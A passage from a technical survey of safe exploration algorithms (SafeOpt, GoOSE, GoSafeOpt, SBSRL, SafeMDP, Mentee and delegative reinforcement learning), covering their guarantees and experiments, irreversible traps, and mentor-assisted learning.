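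CoLSafe stopped enlarging its safe set after about 60 trials, while SafeOpt went on to certify a larger one. CoLSafe estimates the function by averaging readings from neighbouring points, and this average can be wrong by as much as the function changes within the neighbourhood. Its error bound therefore never falls below L times the neighbourhood's radius, however many readings it has.

Faster computing does not change the number of trials needed to cover the options. But a search may not have to cover them.

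### Certifying only what the search needs

A user usually wants one good setting, not a complete map of the safe ones. Suppose the seed is at one corner of the unit cube, the best setting is at the opposite corner, and everything in between is safe. If each trial certifies all settings within 0.1 in every variable, ten trials along the diagonal are enough to certify the far corner, whether there are 2 variables or 20. To follow the diagonal, though, the algorithm has to know which way to go.

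In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause present GoOSE, an algorithm that lets an ordinary optimizer, with no safety rules of its own, suggest where to explore. GoOSE keeps a set of settings it has certified as safe and a larger set that could still turn out to be safe. The optimizer suggests a setting from the larger set. If GoOSE has already certified that setting, the optimizer may try it. Otherwise, GoOSE takes readings at safe settings that could help certify the suggested setting, until it can either certify the setting or rule it out.

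On random functions of one and two variables, GoOSE found good settings faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt. The advantage was larger with two variables, where the safe set has a longer boundary, most of which is irrelevant to the search. In simulations of a rover on maps of Mars with 100 to 150 tiles per side, where the danger was slopes that were too steep, GoOSE needed 30% as many samples to find a first safe path as an algorithm that explored without a goal.

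The theorem for GoOSE still allows for the worst case, in which the optimizer's suggestions force GoOSE to explore the whole reachable set. Turchetta and colleagues also departed from the theorem in their tests by using a fixed width of three standard deviations for the confidence bounds and not using a Lipschitz constant. They fitted the model of each Mars map to 1,000 measurements at random locations, which they said could come from satellite images. A rover could not have safely collected those measurements itself.

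In 2019, Johannes Kirschner and colleagues introduced LineBO, which searches along one line at a time through the space of settings. With 40 variables, one line for each and five trials per line, it would take 200 trials, while testing every combination of five values per variable would take about 10²⁸. They used a safe version to tune the beam of the Swiss free-electron laser, a particle accelerator that produces X-ray pulses, adjusting up to 40 parameters.

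This is by far the largest number of tuned parameters among these methods, but searching a limited number of lines misses most of the space. If a good setting requires changing several variables together, it may not be on any line the algorithm tries. Fiedler and colleagues also list this work among those that set the width of the confidence bounds by a rule of thumb, so its safety theorem did not cover the actual runs.

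### Watching the trial as it happens

SafeOpt learns one safety value from each complete run of a machine. GoSafeOpt, the algorithm of Sukhija and colleagues, also records the states the machine passes through, such as the positions and speeds of a robot arm. A controller that was safe for a whole run is also safe from every state along that run. Each safe run therefore provides a backup controller for many states.

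This lets GoSafeOpt try controllers it has not certified. At each measurement, it checks whether a recorded state is close enough to the current one for the backup controller to still be safe. For example, suppose a recorded run never came closer than 0.5 metres to a wall, the safety margin changes by at most one metre per metre of difference in state, and the arm can move at most 0.02 metres between checks. The new controller may then continue as long as the arm is within 0.48 metres of a recorded state. Beyond that distance, the backup takes over. If the new controller finishes its run without a switch, GoSafeOpt adds it to the safe set, even if an unsafe gap separates it from the seed.

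The robot arm had six or seven state variables, but the researchers tuned only two to four parameters:

- With two parameters in simulation, GoSafeOpt came within 0.007 of the best value found by an exhaustive grid search, while SafeOpt hardly improved on its starting point. GoSafeOpt was safe in 99.9% of trials and SafeOpt in all of them.
- With four parameters in simulation, GoSafeOpt made no unsafe trials. A method that only discourages unsafe trials performed about as well but made more than 15 of them on average.
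- With three parameters on a real arm, GoSafeOpt was safe in all three runs of 50 trials and found a better controller than a version of SafeOpt built for larger parameter spaces.

GoSafeOpt handles many state variables because it records the states it visits instead of searching a grid of them. It does not reduce the number of trials needed to cover many tuning parameters, a problem the paper leaves to other methods.

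In return, GoSafeOpt needs frequent measurements of the state, a known starting state and a known bound on how far the machine can move between measurements. The harm must also depend on the worst moment of a run, such as the closest approach to a wall. The method does not work for harm that adds up over time, because the amounts before and after the switch could each stay within the safety limit while their sum exceeds it.

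### Checking a policy in many imagined worlds

A learner can get even more information from each run by modelling how its actions change its situation. In a ten-second drive at 60 commands a second, a car that tracks seven quantities produces 600 examples of how those quantities change, whereas SafeOpt would get one score from the same drive.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses such examples in an algorithm called SBSRL. The algorithm generates M random models of how the environment might behave, then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a tightened budget in every model. If M is large enough, at least one model is probably close to the real environment, and the tightening allows for the remaining difference. As readings accumulate, the algorithm corrects any model that strays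 outside the confidence bounds.

The policy must also pass through situations uncertain enough for the agent to learn something from them. If the most rewarding policy already does so, this rule changes nothing. Learning stops once no safe policy can meet the rule.

The theorem assumes that the noise is Gaussian with known variance. The user must supply a prior model of the environment, a kernel, and an upper limit B on the RKHS norm of the prior model's error. At least one policy must stay within the budget, with room to spare, in every environment that these assumptions allow. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, though the actual cost of a single episode can exceed it. Under some further smoothness conditions, the algorithm also stops after a finite number of episodes with a nearly optimal policy. That policy is nearly optimal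 only among those connected to the starting policies by a continuous path of safe policies, a set much like SafeOpt's reachable set.

The number of imagined models must satisfy

M ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))).

Here n is the number of state variables, ζ is how close one of the models must come to the real environment, and φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. Ignoring φ, with B = 2 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 250 models for two state variables, 14,000 for four and 5.5 million for seven. The number of models still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, but this is much better than exponential growth in real trials because the models are simulated. Prior knowledge also helps a great deal. With B = 1, seven state variables need only about 150 models.

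But φ can't really be ignored. The budget must shrink by ζ√n·T²C/σ, where T is the number of steps in an episode, C the highest possible cost per step and σ the standard deviation of the noise. For seven state variables, 100 steps, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, keeping the reduction to 1 requires one of the models to match the environment to within about four millionths everywhere, which a random function very rarely does. Vignola and colleagues describe their formula as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer models were enough in practice.

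In the Gaussian process experiments, SBSRL used 30 models to learn to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. It stayed within its safety limit throughout and performed almost as well as possible, while a version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both tasks. These experiments follow the theorem only loosely. Besides using few models, the main runs drew fresh randomness at every simulated step, a shortcut the proof does not cover, and discouraged violations with a fixed penalty instead of ruling them out.

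A version for larger problems replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks. It controlled simulated four-legged and humanoid robots and stayed within the cost limit throughout training. It also drove a real race car around tyres. The car had seven state variables and two controls, but each input to its networks had 45 numbers because it included recent measurements to deal with delays. Over 75 episodes in each of three repetitions, the car earned more reward than its starting policy and kept the cost within the limit.

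According to the paper, the theorems do not cover the neural network version, since nothing guarantees that one of the five networks is close to the real environment. This version also needed a good deal of data beforehand. The car's data was 25,000 steps recorded under a safe but mediocre policy, while the policy that collected the simulated robots' data could itself be unsafe. These results are good evidence that checking a policy against several models prevents many violations and that the approach works on complex machines, but they do not show that anyone can certify safety in 45 dimensions.

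### Plans that were on no list

All these algorithms receive their options in advance. For SafeOpt, GoOSE, GoSafeOpt and CoLSafe, the options form a finite set. SBSRL allows infinitely many policies, but its designers have already fixed what the agent can measure and which controls it has. A capable agent can combine actions into plans that nobody wrote down, and it can gain new actions by making tools or persuading people to help.

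The number of plans is a problem, but justifying a slope limit for all of them is a bigger one. With 100 basic actions, there are 10²⁰ plans of ten steps, far too many to check one by one. But the safety proof doesn't require a complete list, as the balls in LoS-GP-UCB show. It requires a distance between any two options and a slope limit that holds for all of them. An engineer may be able to work out a limit from physics for a fixed set of controls. For plans that nobody has thought of, the engineer would have to vouch for the limit without knowing which plans it covers.

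Testing each part of a plan separately does not show whether the parts are safe together. Bleach and ammonia are both ordinary cleaning products, but mixing them produces a toxic gas. Someone who tested 20 cleaning products one at a time would still have 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three left to test.

### Describing behaviour with a few numbers

One way to reduce the number of trials such an agent needs is to describe its behaviour with a few numbers and vary only those. The quadrotor could fly along infinitely many paths, but its engineers tuned only two gains. Designers of a more general agent could tune how much money it may spend without approval, how fast it may move, and how unusual a situation must be before it asks a person. By the earlier count, tuning these three settings would take 125 trials.

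The best argument for this approach is that some limits apply to every plan, including plans nobody has foreseen. If the moving parts of a robot arm weigh 10 kilograms and its motors cannot move them faster than 0.25 metres per second, the designers know that the kinetic energy of those parts is at most about 0.3 joules, whatever the agent is trying to do.

However, the speed limit accounts only for the danger of being hit, and a slow arm can still open a gas valve. As with a learned distance, no slope limit works if a safe plan and an unsafe one have the same description. Designers can add a number to the description for each further hazard, but each added number multiplies the number of trials, and they can do this only for hazards they have identified.

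The effect of a setting can also change. The quadrotor's controller always responded to the same gains in the same way. But an agent that keeps learning may use a 100-dollar spending limit quite differently in March than it did in January, and the January readings would then no longer show which limits are safe. The designers could stop the agent from learning while they tune the settings, or build it so that the settings fully determine what it does. Either would restore the conditions of the proof, but the result would be much closer to a controller than to a general learning agent.

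## Harm that cannot be undone

Neither SafeOpt nor its proof relies on recovering from a mistake. As long as the proof's conditions hold, the algorithm works as well when a bad trial would kill a patient as when it would only waste time.

But SafeOpt's proof assumes that each trial does not affect later ones. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, therefore call SafeOpt "essentially a bandit algorithm", meaning that it can pick any certified option in any round, whatever it picked before. The assumption fails for a car joining a motorway, because once the car has joined, it no longer has the options it had a minute earlier.

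### States, traps and ergodicity

The standard model of such situations is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent chooses an action, moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and usually receives a reward. A trap is a state, or group of states, that the agent can enter but never leave. A process is ergodic if the agent can get from every state to every other state by choosing suitable actions, so an ergodic process has no traps.

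*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) informally describes an ergodic environment as one in which "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Most exploration algorithms with strong guarantees assume ergodicity, but few physical systems are ergodic. A robot helicopter, for example, cannot recover on its own after a crash. Human learners try to avoid such mistakes. A novice flying a radio-controlled helicopter keeps it low enough to land safely if he switches it off, and a skier avoids a slope into a valley that has no lift.

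A trap need not be harmful in itself. Suppose a rover moves among five squares arranged in a ring, A to E, with heights of 1.0, 1.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 metres. It can drive down any drop between neighbouring squares, but climbing more than 0.4 metres damages it. The drop from B into C is harmless, and so is C itself, but the rover cannot safely climb the 0.7 metres back. It can still return to B the other way round the ring, by climbing 0.1 metres to D, 0.3 to E, 0.1 to A and 0.2 to B. If E were 1.1 metres high, the climb from D would be 0.5 metres, and the rover could not leave C and D without damaging itself. A rule that requires only that each move and each square be harmless would allow the drop into C in both cases.

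### Requiring a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy safe if the agent could return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability, such as 98%, whenever the experimenters recalled it. They considered three simpler definitions and showed that each fails.

The first labels individual states and actions as safe or unsafe. In the counterexample, a reasonably safe policy and a policy certain to end in a trap both begin with the same action in the same state, so the action by itself is neither safe nor unsafe.

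The second requires only that some way home exists. A hiker may know that one of two bridges will hold but not which one. A way home then certainly exists, but the hiker has an even chance of choosing the wrong bridge.

The third uses the average of all possible worlds. Suppose a road home is either always open or always closed, with equal probability. In the average world, the road is open on half of all attempts, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get home eventually. In reality, the agent has a 50% chance of never getting home.

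Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a safe policy exists under the correct definition is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for all cases. Their algorithm instead calculates a lower bound on the chance of getting home and keeps that bound above the chosen level. This keeps it safe, but it may reject some safe policies. It first finds the best policy for returning, then the best exploration policy that respects the bound, and it recalculates both after every step.

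The test used real height data for a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, where a simulated rover took 15,000 steps. The score was the reduction in uncertainty (entropy) about the terrain.

| Required chance of getting home | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The rover with no requirement soon got stuck in a crater and learned little after that. Requiring a way home therefore improved exploration, and a looser requirement improved it more than a strict one. A requirement of 100% was impossible to meet. When the 98% requirement applied to the average world, the rover did as badly as with no requirement.

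These percentages depend on the agent's beliefs about the terrain, which the researchers built from satellite measurements of the same area. A rover with badly wrong beliefs could get stuck far more often than 2% of the time.

### SafeOpt with a map

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended SafeOpt's certification rule to agents that move around. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, knows in advance which state each action leads to but does not know which states are unsafe. It approves a new state only if it passes three checks:

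- **Safe.** The new state passes SafeOpt's own test.
- **Reachable.** The agent can get there in one step from an approved state.
- **Returnable.** The agent can get back from there to the approved states by passing only through certified ones.

If the rover in the ring starts with A and B approved and the only other place it has certified is C, C fails the third check. The rover can instead approach from the other side, approving E from A and then D from E, because it can climb back each time. After that, it can also approve C.

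In each round, SafeMDP follows the shortest approved route to the most uncertain state where a measurement might enlarge its safe set, and measures there. The safe seed must also be free of traps, meaning that the agent can get from any seed state to any other without leaving the seed. A single state where the agent can stay put meets this requirement.

The theorem uses SafeOpt's assumptions about the norm, the Lipschitz constant and the noise, and also assumes a finite number of states and actions with known, deterministic results. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state. After finitely many measurements, it has certified every state that it could safely reach and leave, given how accurately it can measure.

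Turchetta and colleagues also tested SafeMDP on a 120 by 70 metre area of Martian terrain. The rover could not climb slopes steeper than 30 degrees, so the researchers set the safety limit at 25 degrees. Whether a slope was safe depended on the direction of travel, so the rover could drive down into a crater without exceeding the limit and then have no safe way out.

| Explorer | Checks slopes | Checks the way back | What happened |
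|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Yes | Yes | Safely explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach |
| Without the return check | Yes | No | Soon got stuck |
| Without the slope check | No | Yes | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random | No | No | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The explorer without the slope check searched for a return route, but it modeled Mars as flat, so it calculated that it could return from anywhere.

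The theorem did not cover these runs. The researchers tuned the kernel to get both safety and useful exploration, certified states without the Lipschitz constant, and used a fixed width for the confidence intervals, aiming for safety in each round instead of over the whole run. That difference matters a great deal when harm is irreversible. With an independent 1% risk in each of the experiment's 525 rounds, the chance of at least one accident would be 99.5%.

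### A faster version

Murali and colleagues keep the three checks but, like CoLSafe, replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby readings. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, keeps running totals for every state and updates only the totals of states near a new reading, so the time per reading does not grow with the number of readings. It first enlarges the safe set, then looks for the policy with the highest reward inside it.

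It requires a finite set of states, a map of where each action leads, a safe seed, well-behaved noise and a known Lipschitz constant for both the reward and safety, but no limit on the RKHS norm. Under these assumptions, every state the agent visits is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, and the agent ends up with a policy close to the best one in the safe region.

The gap that counts as "close" can be large because, as with CoLSafe, part of the error remains however many readings there are and adds up over all future rewards. With the settings from the paper's experiments, the guarantee allows a shortfall of just over 16, out of a possible 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

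In a 20 by 20 grid, neither CoLSafe-MDP nor an older algorithm based on Gaussian processes made an unsafe move. On a 40 by 40 map of Martian terrain, CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds without an unsafe move, while the older algorithm took 10.73 seconds and made one. The paper reports that CoLSafe-MDP certified 1,979 safe states and the older algorithm 674. The 1,979 cannot be a count of different squares, because the map has only 1,600 and about a sixth of them are unsafe.

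These tests show that the method is fast, but not whether it avoids traps. In both grids, safety depended only on the square, and the agent could always undo a move by stepping back, so any certified square next to an approved one automatically passed the return check. The artificial grid and the Mars grid also used the same Lipschitz constant, 0.08, although the paper gives no reason why the two should be equally smooth.

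### When the agent has no map

SafeMDP and CoLSafe-MDP both assume that the agent knows where every action leads. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies agents that do not know this. For each action, such an agent has a set of possible next states, and it may take the action only if all of them lie in a zone where it can stay forever without breaking a constraint. Experience inside the zone rules out some of these states, which lets the zone grow. The process stops when neither the zone nor the agent's model can improve further.

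Yang and colleagues prove that the zone cannot grow unless the agent can learn something about what lies outside it from experience inside it. This requires some form of smoothness, as in SafeOpt, but here the condition applies to the effects of actions as well as to their safety. The final zone may be smaller than the region that is actually safe. If the agent knows nothing about the effects of its actions, Yang and colleagues consider safe exploration "almost impossible".

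Their zone excludes states where a car is too close to a wall to brake in time, because harm has become unavoidable even though none has happened yet. It does not exclude the rover's trap, because a rover that drives back and forth between C and D forever breaks no constraint. Designers therefore have to decide whether losing options counts as harm. If it does, they also need to check that the agent can return.

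A return check covers only the changes that the state description includes, so designers have to choose which changes matter enough to include. In the Mars experiments, the state was the rover's position. A rover that crushed a unique rock and drove home would be back in its original state. If the description included everything, down to the charge in the battery and the tracks in the dust, the rover could never return to an earlier state, and the check would forbid every move.

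### Heaven or Hell

All these methods begin with some knowledge of what is safe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues explain why in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), using a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which.

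Suppose the agent picks the first action with probability p. It is then ruined with probability p if that action leads to Hell, and with probability 1 − p if the other one does. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, so no method of choosing can guarantee better than even odds of avoiding ruin in both worlds. The agent learns which action leads to Hell as soon as it acts, but by then the knowledge is useless. In the earlier problem of hidden hazards, the learner never found out.

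The argument needs four premises:

1. Nothing the agent can observe beforehand distinguishes the two actions.
2. The agent cannot come back from Hell.
3. The agent has no prior knowledge and nobody to ask.
4. Success means doing nearly as well as an agent that chose correctly from the start.

Researchers avoid the problem by dropping one of the assumptions that create it. Most learning theory assumes that harm can be undone, for example by resetting the agent from time to time or by assuming that it can get from any state to any other. SafeOpt instead relies on outside information, because its user supplies a safe seed and a smoothness limit. Plaut and colleagues also provide outside help, by letting the agent consult a mentor. In many real cases, it is also possible to learn about a danger without trying the action. For example, a doctor can examine a new drug's chemistry before anyone swallows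 it.

Dropping the fourth premise can make success meaningless. Some researchers compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell counts as successful by this standard, because all its actions are equally bad.

### An agent that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that pursuing even this weak kind of success can destroy an agent. They consider asymptotically optimal agents, whose expected future reward converges to the best they could still get from their current position. This must happen with probability 1 in every computable environment (roughly, any that a computer program could simulate), including ones with traps.

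Their main theorem also requires the No Heaven assumption, which is that in the real environment the agent never reaches a point after which its reward stays near the maximum forever. Under this assumption, any event that one could describe will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. Inaccessible means that after some point the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to bring the event about with at least some fixed probability.

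If the event is the agent's destruction, then the agent is either destroyed or eventually loses the ability to get itself destroyed. The researchers call the second outcome incapacitation. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world, like a person, must have lost a huge amount of ability if it can no longer reach any means of destroying itself.

The proof first shows that such an agent must try everything. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a situation is a weighted average of future rewards, so the highest possible value is 1.

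1. Suppose the agent carries out some plan 20 times and then never again, although suitable occasions keep arising.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the agent carries out the plan for the 21st time. After that, it gives the maximum reward for ever.
3. The agent never makes the 21st attempt, so it sees the same things in both environments and acts in the same way.
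4. In the second environment, each missed occasion was a chance to obtain a value of 1. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value stays some distance below 1. So it never becomes optimal there, although it was supposed to become optimal in every computable environment.

The agent must therefore carry out every computable plan infinitely often if the occasion for it keeps recurring. If a plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε on each attempt, the agent's chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. With ε at one in a million, this bound is about 37% after a million attempts and less than 0.01% after ten million.

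The No Heaven assumption matters in the fourth step because an agent that already gets the maximum reward forever loses nothing if it stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that all known asymptotically optimal agents try everything, so the result applies to them even without the assumption. They also prove a slightly weaker version for agents that are optimal only on average over time.

The theorem puts no limit on how long it takes for an agent to be destroyed or incapacitated, so an agent could work usefully for a thousand years first. "Inaccessible" is also broader than "incapacitated". If an agent's designers protect it better and better, so that the chance of destruction under any plan falls towards zero, destruction becomes inaccessible in the paper's sense, even if the agent is not incapacitated. Cohen and colleagues would presumably answer that an agent whose every plan is harmless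 to itself cannot do very much, but that is a judgement about the world that the proof does not establish.

The requirement that an agent succeed in every computable environment is the easiest premise to question. One reader objected that these environments include worlds where the laws of physics change tomorrow, and people know that ours will not. Cohen replied that people are only pretty sure of this, and that more realistic doubts still leave a choice between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction. The paper mentions that one of its authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, so he never found out.

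### Whether to aim for optimality at all

When Cohen presented the paper online, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, questioned its conclusion that researchers need more theory about the "parenting" of artificial agents. He asked why the conclusion was not simply to build Bayes-optimal agents. The paper mentions one such agent, Hutter's theoretical AIXI, which starts with a probability for every computable environment, updates these probabilities as it learns, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring when further exploration no longer seems worth the risk, which the paper calls reasonable.

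An example from the paper shows how such an agent stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or possibly 0 forever. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the second action never gives a reward and 1/4 that it does so from the start. Each reward counts 10% less than the one before. At the start, trying the second action once and then taking whichever action looks better has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it never gives a reward rises to 102/103. The expected value of one more try is then less than 0.46, which is below the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent never tries the second action again.

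Cohen replied to Dai that how much a Bayes-optimal agent explores depends entirely on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. Almost any behaviour is Bayes-optimal for some prior. A Bayesian agent balances learning and staying safe better than an asymptotically optimal one, but nothing ensures that it finds the right balance. If a parent or mentor can steer the agent towards situations where learning and staying safe conflict less, designers might as well use one.

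Dai is right that the theorem applies only to agents with a particular goal, and nobody has to build those. But Bayesian optimality doesn't guarantee safety either. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 0.5 forever, or try an action that destroys it with probability q and otherwise gives a reward of 1 forever. Trying the action has an expected value of 1 − q. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore tries it if it puts q at 40%, accepting a 40% chance of destruction, but not if it puts q at 60%. A designer could reduce the risk the agent accepts by adding a penalty for destruction beyond the loss of future reward, but then somebody has to choose the size of the penalty.

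Rohin Shah, who had taken part in the debate about constraints, accepted the theorem but argued that some exploration can still be safe. He wrote that he tries new foods without knowing whether he will like them, but confident that they will not kill him. An agent with a good model of the world can likewise look for places where it is uncertain about the reward but fairly sure that nothing will go permanently wrong.

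### Why SafeOpt does not have to try everything

SafeOpt explores as Shah describes, trying only settings it has already certified as safe. This restriction doesn't conflict with its theorem, which compares the result only with the best setting in the reachable set.

The argument about trying everything does not apply to SafeOpt. In the earlier worked example, SafeOpt never tried the better setting at 1.4, beyond the unsafe gap. If the function were identical up to the gap but many times better at 1.4, SafeOpt would get the same readings and stop at the same place. Stopping there would be a failure for an asymptotically optimal agent, but SafeOpt's theorem still holds because 1.4 is not in the reachable set of either function. The smoothness limit also rules out many such functions, whereas an agent that must succeed in every computable environment can never rule out a sudden large reward.

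How much an agent loses by staying within the reachable set depends on what lies beyond it. Suppose the agent in the Heaven or Hell problem can also stay where it is, and knows that this is safe. If it follows SafeOpt's rule and has no evidence about the other two actions, it will stay there forever, so it will never reach Hell or Heaven. A rover that stays on a plain next to a crater loses little. But if a patient's only known safe treatment relieves the symptoms of a slowly fatal disease, the cure may lie outside the reachable set, and SafeOpt's guarantee would hold even if the patient never received it.

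## Asking for help, abstaining and other substitutes for the missing conditions

SafeOpt can explore only as far as its seed, readings and slope limit allow. Researchers have proposed several ways for an agent to learn when one of these is missing. The agent can ask a mentor, avoid unfamiliar situations, or refuse any action that a plausible theory predicts will do harm. Each proposal replaces at least one of SafeOpt's conditions but adds its own assumptions.

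### Letting a mentor do the exploring

Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent that has to try everything ends up destroyed or incapacitated, then designed an agent, Mentee, that never explores by itself. At each step, Mentee either takes the action that looks best on its current beliefs or lets a mentor act in its place. The mentor replaces the safe seed, since every exploratory action comes from someone who already knows how to behave.

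Mentee starts with a probability for every computable environment and for every policy the mentor might have, and updates these as it learns. It hands over more often when it expects to learn more. The measure is the expected information gain, which is how far Mentee expects its probabilities to move if it watches the mentor for a while. The probability of handing over is

β = Σₘ Σₖ min{1, (η/m)·V(m, k)} / (m²(m + 1)),

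where V(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring. The number m runs over all whole numbers from 1, k runs from 0 to m − 1, and η is a constant that the designers choose. The weights 1/(m²(m + 1)) add up to 1, so β is a valid probability.

Suppose Mentee is evenly split on a question that observing the mentor once would settle, has nothing else left to learn, and has been in this position for some time. The expected information gain is then one bit. With η = 0.1, the value in the paper's experiments, Mentee hands control to the mentor on about 6.4% of steps. If Mentee is already 99% sure of the answer, the expected gain is 0.08 bits, and it hands over control on about 0.5% of steps.

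Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over approaches zero, and that Mentee's expected future reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, and handing over at a fixed rate forever would give it an infinite amount. The proof requires the true environment and the mentor's real policy to be among the possibilities Mentee considers.

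This result is weaker than it sounds because it compares Mentee with a mentor "from the same position". If Mentee falls into a trap, the mentor in the comparison is in the same trap. Cohen and colleagues also say that only the exploration is safe. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it may misjudge an unfamiliar situation and destroy itself.

Mentee was tested on a 10 by 10 grid containing reward dispensers and traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise walked at random. On average over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor on only about 6.7% of steps. All the agents knew in advance that a square could hold only a wall, a dispenser, a trap or nothing, so the test did not include any kind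 of hazard they didn't already know was possible.

### Learning which actions the mentor would allow

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, set a harder standard, comparing the agent with one that had acted optimally from the start, so an agent that falls into a trap fails. The mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor, must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state must have at least some small probability ε of taking the best long-term action.

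The agent works from a finite list of hypotheses. Each describes both how the world behaves and how the advisor behaves.

1. At the start of each stretch of time, the agent picks one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and plans the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses still on its list. If the advisor might take that action in this state under every one of them, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act.
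3. It updates the probabilities and drops any hypothesis that has become too unlikely.

The second step keeps the agent out of traps as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, because the real advisor would not take an action that led into a trap. In the Heaven or Hell problem, suppose the agent has two hypotheses. Each puts Hell behind a different door and has the advisor always take the other door. The agent asks once, sees which door the advisor takes, and drops the wrong hypothesis, which it could not have identified by reasoning alone.

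The agent can become much better than its advisor. Suppose that in every state, the advisor has a one-in-ten chance of taking the best action. Its chance of taking ten best actions in a row is one in ten billion, but the agent can learn to do it every time.

Under the theorem, planning 16 times as far ahead halves the limit on the agent's average loss and doubles the limit on the number of delegations. Doubling the number of hypotheses almost triples the limit on the loss. This approach works for a problem with a short list of possible worlds and a finite number of states, but in an open environment an agent may never be in exactly the same state twice.

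### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states. Their agent knows nothing about its environment beforehand, cannot start again after a mistake, and never observes its reward. It can only ask the mentor, who then shows what they would do in the current state. Regret is how much less reward the agent earns than the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. They prove that over a run of T steps, regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than T, so the average regret per step and the share of steps with a question approach zero as T grows.

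To ask less often, the agent has to use an answer from one state in another. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption that allows this local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding a catastrophe when the agent takes action a in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. For any two states s and s′, the assumption is

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L·d(s, s′).

In words, using the mentor's answer from a similar state costs little compared with using the right answer for this one.

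SafeOpt's smoothness condition compares the safety of two settings, while local generalization compares two actions in the same state. Suppose two patients have the same infection, but the right antibiotic saves 99% of patients like the first and only 80% of patients like the second, who is much frailer. Safety changes steeply between them, but local generalization holds if the same antibiotic is right for both. It fails for two nearly identical patients if penicillin is right for one and the other is allergic to it, unless the distance measure counts the allergy as a big difference. When the mentor always acts optimally, SafeOpt's kind of smoothness implies local generalization, so local generalization is the weaker condition.

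The agent also doesn't need to know L, whereas SafeOpt cannot certify anything without a value for it. But the theorem's bound on regret is proportional to L, so a user who doesn't know L cannot tell how much protection a run of a given length provides.

The algorithm chooses a distance ε in advance and then repeats four steps.

1. A standard learning method predicts the mentor's action in the current state.
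2. The agent looks for a state within ε of this one in which it asked for help and the mentor took the predicted action.
3. If there is none, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor does and records the answer.
4. If there is one, it takes the predicted action. It also asks at random now and then, to improve the predictions.

If the learning method makes R wrong predictions in a run, each one that the agent acts on adds at most L·ε to the chance of a catastrophe, because the mentor took the same action in a state at most ε away. The total added risk is therefore at most L·ε·R. Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n + 1)), where n is the number of quantities that describe a state. They show that R grows roughly as T^(1/(2n + 2)), so the total added risk shrinks as T^(−1/(2n + 2)). A catastrophe can cost the agent the reward of all the remaining steps, up to T, which gives regret of the order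 of

T · T^(−1/(2n + 2)) = T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)).

The theorem has the same exponent, multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of T.

With this guarantee, unlike SafeOpt's, the user can't choose a failure probability for a particular run. The risk added to the mentor's own risk approaches zero only as T grows.

### What the questions cost

Ignoring the logarithm, the average regret per step falls as T^(−1/(2n + 2)), so halving it takes 2^(2n + 2) times as many steps. The random questions in the fourth step also take up a T^(−1/(2n + 2)) share of all steps.

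| Quantities describing a state (n) | Extra steps needed to halve the average regret | Share of steps with a random question in a run of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 times as many | 3% |
| 2 | 64 times as many | 10% |
| 5 | 4,096 times as many | 32% |
| 10 | about 4.2 million times as many | 53% |

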